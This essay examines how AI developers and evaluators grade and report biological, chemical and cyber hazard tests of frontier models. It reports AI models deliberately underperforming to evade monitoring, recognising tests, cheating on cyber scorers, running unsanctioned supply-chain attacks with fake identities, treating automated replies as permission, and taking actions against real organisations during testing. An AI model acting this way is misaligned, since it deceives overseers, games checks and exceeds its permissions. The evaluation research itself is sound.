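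The open-ended questions vary the attacker's resources, equipment and aims, and some run over several turns of conversation. Google writes that the responses "are examined" for signs that they would help an attacker, but does not say who or what examines them. It found that the answers were generally accurate and that their main benefit was saving time. They offered little beyond what was already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker with low to medium resources would need.

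A model grader with a reference answer could check whether such answers are accurate. Judging whether they are new or detailed enough is harder, because the examiner has to know what is already on the web and where a poorly equipped person would get stuck. Human experts therefore probably examined the answers, and Google describes its overall decision as "expert-led". But a model could have scored or sorted the answers before the experts saw them. Google also does not give the number of questions, the rate of agreement between examiners, or the share of answers that contained usable detail, so readers have no score to correct for grading errors.

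Google's other evidence came from people. Experts red-teamed Gemini 3 Pro on scenarios they had designed, and compared what they obtained at each stage with a short summary of what the internet alone would provide. This should give the experts a common point of comparison, which is useful because the exercise was not scored. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial of physical laboratory work, in which Panoplia Laboratories compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and helped fund it. Google counts the trial among the evidence that does not show uplift, but gives no figures from it.

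Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical capability level for CBRN, or even the "alert threshold" meant to warn that a model may be close. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level, though later analysis satisfied the company that it had not. Between the two models, Google revised its framework to give more weight to the real-world harm it would expect. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on LAB-Bench than Deep Think but did not reach the alert threshold. The new threshold may well be better calibrated, as Google says, but Google does not express it as a score, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the model's answers and how much from the new definition.

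Readers may also need more than one document to follow a later model's evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for Google's approach to content-safety evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs them to separate safety reports for full results.

In July 2026, Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reported that Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, said the company had not yet reached a critical capability level. By the time it released Gemini 4 Argon less than three months later, Google could no longer rule out having reached one for biological information. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google saying this and adding that it has put new safeguards in place.

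The CBRN part of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is twelve pages long, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. It has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them, which would mislead both human and model graders. Still, thezvi complained that he often had no way to tell what scores in the wider report meant.

Once the safeguards are in place, a mistake in grading Argon's biology answers would probably change little. Overly strict grading would matter more in areas that Google's finding does not mention, including chemistry.

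### xAI's move to answer keys

xAI was one of the companies for which Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, had found no information on biology tests in June 2025. By August 20, xAI had published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), and a month later it reported biology and chemistry scores for a cheaper model in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). The table compares these with the scores in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April 2026. In both cases xAI tested the model without its safeguards.

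| Test | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-bench | 39.0% | Not reported | Not in these two cards |
| Virology troubleshooting | 54.5% | 54% | 22% |
| WMDP, biology | 85.2% | 91% | 61% |
| ProtocolQA | Not reported | 79% | 79% |
| FigQA (reading scientific figures) | Not reported | 66% | 77% |
| CloningScenarios (genetic cloning) | Not reported | 67% | 60% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 77.5% | 90% | 43% |

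BioLP-bench is the only test in the table that probably needs a grader. Igor Ivanov introduced it in 2024 to measure how well language models understand biological laboratory protocols. Models have to find a mistake in each protocol and would naturally answer with a sentence or two of explanation, so a person or another model has to decide whether the answer identifies the right mistake. A developer that repeats the test on every new release is more likely to use a model as the grader.

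xAI reports the result as "accuracy" and does not describe the answer format, the grader or the rubric. This matters because a model can hedge. If it lists four suspicious steps and one is the planted mistake, a lenient grader will pass the answer and a strict one will fail it. A score of 39.0% could therefore reflect how often Grok 4 Fast found the mistake, or how often it mentioned the mistake among other things.

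xAI had dropped BioLP-bench by the time of the Grok 4.20 card, without giving a reason there. All the biology and chemistry tests in that card are multiple choice. ProtocolQA covers a similar skill, but xAI used the original version with answer options, on which both Grok 4.20 and the human baseline scored 79%. On OpenAI's open-ended version, Astra scored 41% and the median scientist 42%. The people and models differ, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the format, but a drop this large among humans suggests that the options make the questions much easier. Some of the drop could also come from strict grading, which is impossible to separate from difficulty without validation data.

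The human baseline of 22% on the virology test comes from the harder version. xAI calls the test multiple choice but does not say which version Grok 4.20 took. If it took the easier one, the comparison greatly overstates the model's performance relative to humans. xAI also cautions that experts with experience in a question's particular field could probably score higher than the human baseline.

xAI also makes a mistake in describing its results. It writes that Grok 4.20 did worse than humans on CloningScenarios, but in its own table the model is ahead by 67% to 60%. Multiple-choice scores are still only as reliable as the reporting around them. xAI sets no indicative threshold for any of these tests either, so readers don't know what score would have led it to a different conclusion.

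xAI also used model graders elsewhere in the Grok 4.20 card. "A separate model" judged whether Grok had helped with or refused several thousand harmful requests in six languages, and a language model marked answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. xAI names neither grader and reports no validation. The refusal grader matters more because xAI cites near-zero rates of harmful answers as evidence that its safeguards work. If the grader mistook partial help for a refusal, the reported rates would be too low.

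### Meta and other developers

Meta's hazard disclosure is harder to assess from the comparisons that cover several developers. The Future of Life Institute looked at Llama 4, an older Meta model. For cybersecurity, it recorded what Meta had tested, such as automating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, and noted that Meta based its challenges on an analysis of possible threats. These details explain how Meta chose the challenges, but not how it scored the attempts or how it reports tests of its newer Muse models.

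Ho and Berg found nothing from Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists no biological or chemical evaluation for DeepSeek's R1 model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports and noted that some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or too little to make a comparison worthwhile. Such comparisons therefore cover the more open companies.

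### Biology in place of chemistry

System cards usually treat chemical and biological weapons as one category, but nearly all the tests are in biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* lists twelve tests and variants across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Only WMDP has a chemistry dataset, and of those three developers only Google reported it.

| Developer | Model and date | Chemistry tests | What marks them |
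|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | WMDP chemistry questions | Answer key |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Multiple-choice benchmarks; open-ended questions; expert red teaming | Answer key; not stated; experts |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast, September 2025, and Grok 4.20, April 2026 | WMDP chemistry questions | Answer key |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | None, according to the Future of Life Institute | Not applicable |
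| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | None among the four tests under "Biological and Chemical" | Not applicable |

OpenAI has no chemistry tests. It explains in the Astra card that it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for both biology and chemistry. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant* card, the section on biological and chemical capability consists of tests on virology, laboratory protocols and tacit knowledge in biology. xAI also puts most of its effort into biology, because it thinks biological weapons could cause the greatest harm, but it reports a chemistry score.

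Using biology as a proxy for chemistry is reasonable at OpenAI's High level, because OpenAI applies the safeguards for the whole category once a model reaches High in biology, and a separate chemistry score would not change that decision. The proxy fails only if a model reaches High in chemistry first. This could happen because making a chemical agent and growing an organism require different skills, so a model that troubleshoots virology experiments well may be better or worse at chemical synthesis.

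The risk is greater at the Critical level, where OpenAI bases its conclusion for the whole category on four tests in which models predict biological measurements. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, which is evidence that it cannot yet design dangerous new biology. But predicting how a mutation affects a protein is only distantly related to inventing a toxic compound, so a model could be much closer to Critical in chemistry without any of these tests detecting it.

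The available chemistry scores don't show whether a model can use its knowledge to help someone through a practical problem, which long-form tasks and uplift trials are meant to test. Grok 4.20 scored 90% on the WMDP chemistry questions, more than twice the human baseline of 43%, leaving little room for later models to improve. A low score would have been reassuring, but this one shows only that the model has knowledge an attacker would need.

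The best public evidence on that question comes from Google's red teaming. In chemistry, experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time by gathering public information, and that its answers lacked enough practical detail or a correct series of steps. Outside testers similarly reported that the model could save time for people with technical training but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less. But Google combines their chemistry and biology findings, so a reader cannot tell whether the model helped more in one than the other.

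### When a card mentions no grader

A developer that does not mention a grader may not have needed one, because multiple-choice answers, such as those behind xAI's chemistry scores, can be scored without a grader. For these tests, the important details are how many options are correct, how images were handled and where the human baseline came from.

If a card reports a percentage score for written answers, a person or a model graded them, even if the card doesn't mention it. OpenAI's ProtocolQA results are an example, and xAI's BioLP-bench score probably is too. In these cases, the missing details about grading could change the result.

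There may also be no grader because the developer ran no such test. OpenAI's list of tests includes no long-form chemistry task, so there was nothing for a model to grade. A reader who sees "Biological and Chemical" above a row of scores could easily assume that the tests covered both.

Google's open-ended chemistry questions do not fit neatly into any of these situations. Someone or something graded the answers, but Google does not publish a score or identify the grader. One sentence naming the grader would resolve this without revealing any of the questions.

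STREAM's grader criteria do not apply to multiple-choice tests, and a developer fails them if it used a model grader and left out the details. But STREAM mostly does not penalize a developer for never running a chemistry test, because reviewers apply most of the criteria to one reported test at a time. If a developer reported only multiple-choice biology tests, the grader criteria would not apply, and leaving out chemistry would not lower its marks for those tests.

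## Cyber results

A program can usually tell whether a cyberattack has worked, so most cyber scores need no model grader. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attack can reach it, and software checks whether the model submits the correct string. A cyber range extends this to a whole network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its ranges as controlled, simulated networks in which an agent works over many steps towards a goal such as finding protected data.

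This kind of check avoids most of the grading errors that affect short-answer biology tests, because the score doesn't depend on how fluently or oddly a model phrases its answer. But someone still has to decide what a captured flag means, based on whether the model got it fairly and how well defended the target was.

### From attempts to a score

For GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI used more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, which its in-house expert sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. It ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Pass@12 suits a hazard test because an attacker can also try again and will know when an attack has worked.

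Pass@12 is much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a pass@12 of about 72%. To estimate it from 16 attempts, evaluators usually calculate the share of all possible sets of 12 that contain a success. One success in 16 then gives 75%, and two give 95%. However, OpenAI says it recorded the metric "over the best set of rollouts", which could mean it picked the 12 most successful attempts. In that case, one success would give 100%.

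Pass@12 also requires a very reliable check. The hypothetical strict grader, which rejects 97% of wrong answers, would wrongly pass at least one of 12 failed attempts about 31% of the time, so a model that never succeeded would score about 31%. Comparing a flag with the correct string has practically no such error.

For its cyber range, OpenAI ran 30 trials of each of five scenarios. It had previously run only 16 trials of the easier ones, and ChatGPT agent, an earlier system, had failed all 16 on the Simple Privilege Escalation scenario. With 30 trials, ChatGPT agent succeeded once. A system that succeeds one time in 30 would fail 16 times in a row more than half the time, so the earlier result was weak evidence that ChatGPT agent lacked the skill.

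GPT-5's main reasoning model solved none of the five scenarios without hints, while a smaller version solved one of them twice. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model typically stopped sooner. AISI has also found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, allowed it 50 turns per challenge, and it might have found more flags with more turns.

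A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Capturing a flag is therefore strong evidence that a model has a skill, but failing to capture one is much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill. Developers rely on such failures when they conclude that a model is below a threshold, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

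### Credit for partial progress

All-or-nothing scoring leaves out most of what happens in a long attack. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole chain in 2 of 10 attempts. Those attempts alone are consistent with a true success rate between about 6% and 51%, and the count doesn't show how far the other eight got.

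GPT-5 solved 17 of Pattern Labs' 18 easy challenges, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs also reported that the model made significant progress on some of the hard challenges, but OpenAI does not explain in its summary how that progress was judged significant. OpenAI avoided this kind of judgement in its own cyber range by running each scenario a second time with a rough plan as a hint. A model that captures the flag only with the hint has part of the skill, and software can still score both runs.

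ExploitBench, a public benchmark that OpenAI used for Astra, contains 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, a program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). The model makes five attempts at each flaw, and its score counts every sign found in at least one of them. If one attempt shows the first six signs and another shows the first four plus the seventh and eighth, the model scores eight out of 16, or 50%, even though neither attempt showed more than six. If any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the model gets full credit for that flaw.

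Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tested. OpenAI warned that the score may be inflated because the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Astra ran arbitrary code in 31.5% of its attempts on these flaws, compared with 53.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the drop from 100% comes from no longer pooling attempts. But pooling can't explain the whole difference, because a model that succeeds in 31.5% of attempts would succeed at least once in five tries on at most about 85% of the flaws. Familiarity with the older flaws probably explains some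 of the rest, although the newer ones may also be harder.

### Whether a success was legitimate

An agent can capture a flag by exploiting a mistake in the test. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The following month, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a July 2026 cyber evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to understand how its scorer worked.

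ExploitGym, another benchmark in the Astra card, uses a model to deal with this problem. It has 869 challenges, each built around a known flaw, and gives no credit for partial progress. To get credit, the model under test must retrieve a flag by running code on a remote target, and an "agent-based judge" must then confirm that it used the intended flaw and not an unrelated bug or a shortcut.

This judge can only lower the score, because it reviews only attempts that captured the flag. If it wrongly rejected a tenth of the legitimate successes, the reported rate would be a tenth too low. OpenAI reports only the rate after the judge's decisions, and doesn't name the judge model or give its error rate. The rate before those decisions would give readers an upper limit on the legitimate success rate.

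Whether a hazard test should reject unintended exploits is also debatable. A model that breaks in through a flaw the designers never noticed may be more dangerous than one that follows the expected route. But if the shortcut exists only because of how the designers built the test, using it reveals little about how the model would do against real targets. ExploitGym's judge rejects both kinds of exploit.

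In SEC-Bench Pro, the model must find flaws in two JavaScript engines and write code that triggers them. The benchmark's public grader runs that code on the vulnerable version, on a version with the target flaw fixed, and on the latest release. OpenAI found that this method could not reliably identify which flaw the code had triggered, so even a perfect model would have lost marks. OpenAI added an agent that reads the full record of the model's work and tests whether repairing the target source files stops the code from working.

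Testing a repair gives better evidence than judging a transcript, because the test shows whether the code still works. OpenAI also reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer, but it published no figure for how often the agent's conclusions match an expert's. Astra's score can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the earlier card because the grader changed.

### The evidence for Astra's Critical level

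Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help or carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. OpenAI based Astra's designation on its own tests and those of Irregular, a security company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, the company's set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

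| Test of Astra | Target | What decided success | Published check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws | Program | Not needed |
| ExploitGym | 869 challenges on known flaws | Flag, then an agent judge | None |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 known flaws for the model to find | Program, then an auditing agent | None |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs to analyse without source code | Six objectives per program; OpenAI does not state what checks them | None |
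| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges, nearly all on previously unknown flaws | Flag | Not needed |
| In-house expert tests | A browser and an operating system | OpenAI's experts | None |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real products | A verifiable objective set by Irregular | None |

The scores graded by programs rose sharply. On Sandbox Bench, Astra captured 10 of 22 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol captured one. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of the programs within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. But three of the benchmarks in the table use known flaws, and SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, so these four cannot by themselves show that a model can exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems. Sandbox Bench comes closer because its targets resemble software inside OpenAI, though OpenAI notes that further layers of protection surround the real software.

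The in-house expert tests fit the definition best. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not allow them to offer ideas. In the browser test, Astra found several unknown flaws and ran code outside the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra gained higher privileges on a hardened configuration within 12 hours.

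An automatic check would have recorded the first browser result as a success because the code ran, but it took an expert to notice that the target was weaker than intended. The definition also requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two. It reasonably withholds the names and configurations of the products, which may still be unpatched, but readers therefore have to accept its judgement that the targets were hardened.

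Irregular's results are less clear about hardened systems. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but none of the successful attacks was on a "fully hardened" target, a term Irregular does not define. The browser attack in Irregular's tests, for example, worked with the content sandbox switched off, so an attacker would need a second flaw to escape it on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's browser test did not have this limitation, and the two companies may be using different standards.

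Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven challenges rated Elite, the highest of four levels of predicted difficulty. Predicted difficulty has not matched success rates well at the other three levels. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, and Astra solved more of the Hard ones (39%) than the Medium ones (30%). The Elite label may be more accurate, but seven failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 35% on similar challenges.

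Experts also have to judge whether a flaw is new and how serious it is. A tester can partly establish that a flaw is new by running the attack on the latest release, as Irregular did for a flaw in a widely used database. The software's maintainers are better placed to confirm that nobody had reported it before. OpenAI and Irregular have sent their findings to the maintainers or are sending them, which could eventually provide an independent check. OpenAI's definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", but the company publishes no breakdown by severity, so readers can't check how serious the flaws are.

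The automatic results show a large increase over Sol, but the Critical designation depends on expert judgement about the targets. That judgement led to stronger safeguards, so if it was wrong, OpenAI was probably too cautious.

OpenAI designated GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in November. According to Infobae, Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations that informed the Critical assessment separately from "additional informational assessments", so it is easier to see which results counted. This is difficult to see in the Astra card.

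### AISI's own measurements

AISI tests models from several developers on the same tasks. Its narrow suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as web exploitation and cryptography. On expert-level tasks, Digital Watch reports average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two is small and may be noise.

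How far behind a model appears can depend on the type of test. AISI compared recent open models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed models. One open model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks but only as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on cyber ranges. AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

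In December 2026, AISI reported the strongest independent evidence on the second Critical condition. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps without planting a route of attack. The models' only goal was to recover the administrator credential for the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

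| Model | Successful runs | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Recovering the right credential is as clear a result as capturing a flag, but AISI found that a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models therefore started closer to the position of an intruder already inside the network, though they still had no login details. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting positions.

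The network also had no security staff or AI defenders responding to attacks, only automated protection on its machines. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main security features, which did not work well in the simulation. A credential check gives the same result whether or not the attack would have set off alarms in a real company. Astra may be weaker at avoiding detection than at other parts of an attack. In Irregular's smaller set of challenges, it scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51%, but 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

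### Counting actions outside the task

A flag shows whether an agent reached its goal, but not whether it attacked something it had no permission to touch. Before Astra's public release, AISI tested for such attacks by running the model in a simulation with its cyber classifiers switched off, and it published the results on September 28, 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

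The 29.2% figure counts runs with a completed attack, which is probably the easiest outcome to verify because a simulation can record whether the malicious code arrived. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. Runs in which it did only these things may not be counted, so the share with some form of misconduct could be higher.

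Deciding whether an attack was unsanctioned takes more judgement. Even after AISI changed its instructions to confine Astra to a list of local systems, the model occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Someone has to read that reasoning to decide whether the model misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. AISI also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

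Help Net Security reports that AISI reviewed the transcripts, but not whether a model classified the runs. A model could have sorted them first, since AISI develops software for analysing agents' transcripts. One such tool, released in autumn 2026, helps evaluators check their interpretation against the record. AISI also published a statistical framework for assessing model graders in 2025, so it has a way to measure any such sorting. The 29.2% comes with no agreement figure.

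AISI used a different unit, individual actions, when it disclosed an incident in its own testing that summer. In 122 runs of seven models on two ranges, some agents took action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's researchers said these came from "a few connected behaviors" and were not 19 separate cases. One run can produce many actions, so this count can't be converted into a rate comparable with the 29.2%.

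In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, but AISI found that Astra completed unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be correct, because routine coding gives an agent fewer reasons to attack than a cyber exercise does. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although OpenAI included them in the system card.

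METR's work on GPT-5 was not a cyber test, but it is a clearer example of how to report sorted transcripts. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that METR's monitor used o4-mini and checked 789 runs. The monitor found no clear evidence that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR's staff also read transcripts and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test.

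## What reviewers of the published cards have criticised

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI named the model that sorted METR's transcripts and gave the number of runs it checked. Outside reviewers have rarely asked developers for the same details about the graders behind their biology scores. They have mostly asked whether a score was low enough to rule out a danger, how it compares with a human result, whether the testers got the model's best performance, and what the threshold meant. These complaints still affect grading, because one remedy was to replace a test that had an answer key with one that needs a grader.

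### Scores that were supposed to rule out a danger

In the autumn of 2024, Luca Righetti, whose checklist was the starting point for STREAM, challenged OpenAI's rating of o1-preview, then its newest model. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but it rated o1-preview Medium because the model helped trained experts plan an attack better than a search engine did. It did not rate the model High, on the grounds that making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. This mattered because OpenAI had committed not to release a model rated High until safeguards had brought the risk back down.

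OpenAI was developing a test with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study directly whether its model could help a novice in the laboratory, but it released the model before finishing the test. In the meantime it cited three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that a proxy test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly fails it. He did not think any of the three met both conditions.

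| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview, near-final version | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 57% | 74.5% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge | 66.7% | 69.1% | No figure from OpenAI |
| CloningScenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | 60%, with specialised software |

The final version of o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, slightly above the experts' score, which FutureHouse had published with the test but OpenAI did not mention. Righetti suspected that a score of 69% on tacit knowledge might already match expert performance, because the answer keys of hard multiple-choice tests often contain disputed answers. In MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors.

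OpenAI later published figures in the GPT-5 card that support his suspicion. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63% on tacit knowledge, and the experts' consensus scored 80%. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview had already outscored about four in five of the experts, though not their consensus.

CloningScenarios was the only test with a clear gap between the model and the experts. Righetti thought better testing might narrow the gap, since the experts had DNA software and could break each problem into steps, while o1-preview had to answer in one go. The evidence for this was mixed. The US AI Safety Institute had given o1-preview and other models such software and found no clear effect on their cloning scores. But in an earlier OpenAI test with long-form biology questions, GPT-4o's help raised novices' scores from 20–30% to 50–70%, although the model seemed to do very badly by itself.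 A model's own score can be a poor guide to how much it helps a person.

Righetti said he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High, and he doubted that OpenAI could either. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for an outsider to check, which other companies had not done.

In reply, Igor Ivanov, who created BioLP-bench, raised a different problem. Tests meant to measure similar skills showed different gaps between the same two models. An older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA, but 7.1% and 17% on BioLP-bench. Another participant answered that BioLP-bench might just be twice as hard, because both o1-preview and the human experts scored about half as much on it as on ProtocolQA. Ivanov was not sure the two groups of experts were comparable, since he could only afford graduate students and FutureHouse had used scientists with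 doctorates. Grading is another possible cause, because software could mark the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, whereas BioLP-bench probably needs a grader, and a strict one could penalise one model's style of answer more than another's.

OpenAI's later practice meets much of the critique, whether or not the critique prompted it. By the o3 card in April 2025, OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with the open-ended one, and in the GPT-5 card it reported scores from 19 scientists. It also treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that the model met the definition, so it no longer needed to argue that the model fell short. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the scoring of the open-ended test, whereas anyone could check the scoring of the version Righetti criticised against an answer key.

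### Three reports marked against STREAM

Righetti returned to the subject in October 2025 with Tom Reed and Tegan McCaslin. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed. The reviewers chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so the results probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry.

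For most tests, two of the three reviewers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They had less time for the Gemini report, so one person assessed it before the group discussed it. They sent their marks to each company's safety team, invited objections and considered these before settling the results.

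STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, three criteria cover grading by people and three others cover grading by a model, and the criteria for tests with a human baseline differ from those for tests without one. The table gives the counts that Reed and colleagues report for particular tests. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini are the highest for any test in those reports.

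| Report | Test | Criteria that applied | Met at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biological threat questions | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench questions | 23 | 11 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions; WMDP | 19 | 5 (26%) |

The reports did better in combination. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully for some test, and for eight, at least one met it fully. A developer that followed its competitors' best practices could therefore have met twice as many criteria as OpenAI did for its long-form questions. Some of the missing details would have been easy to add, as the reviewers note that a developer could often find the number of questions or the experts' scores in the paper that introduced the test.

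Google's report left out human scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The reviewers acknowledge that one of these comparisons is unfair to the humans, because the virologists took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

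None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria for any test. The reviewers discuss three of these criteria in detail: giving an example question, describing fully how the testers elicited the model's best performance, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. They also offer their own guesses about why developers might have left these out.

A developer might withhold an example question because it could help an attacker, or because a future model might be trained on it. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example with the sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. They point out that, without an example, readers cannot tell from Anthropic's description whether its 33 knowledge questions test recall or planning, or whether they call for a general summary or precise technical detail. An example would also show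 how much judgement the grading required, since there is much more room for error in grading a plan than in grading a single factual answer.

Elicitation details, such as prompts and the number of attempts, might also help an attacker or be commercially valuable. The reviewers suggest giving the full details to an independent body that can publicly confirm the testing was sound. They accept that developers sometimes test under serious time pressure before a release, but see this as a reason to publish more, because more reviewers could then spot problems that a hurried team missed.

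Reed and colleagues reviewed only three reports, all from one spring, and warn that these may not represent current practice. They also excluded uplift trials and red teaming, which provided some of the most important evidence in Anthropic's report. Their overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. In a June 2025 review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg found that Anthropic's account of its biology tests had grown from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4. OpenAI was an exception, as its section for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than its sections for o1 and o3-mini.

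### Two readings of who graded the same test

The three researchers present their marks for each criterion as a grid of coloured cells and give their reasons in a separate spreadsheet. They do not discuss the three criteria about model graders in the text of their paper. However, the number of criteria that applied to each test is some evidence of how they read the reports.

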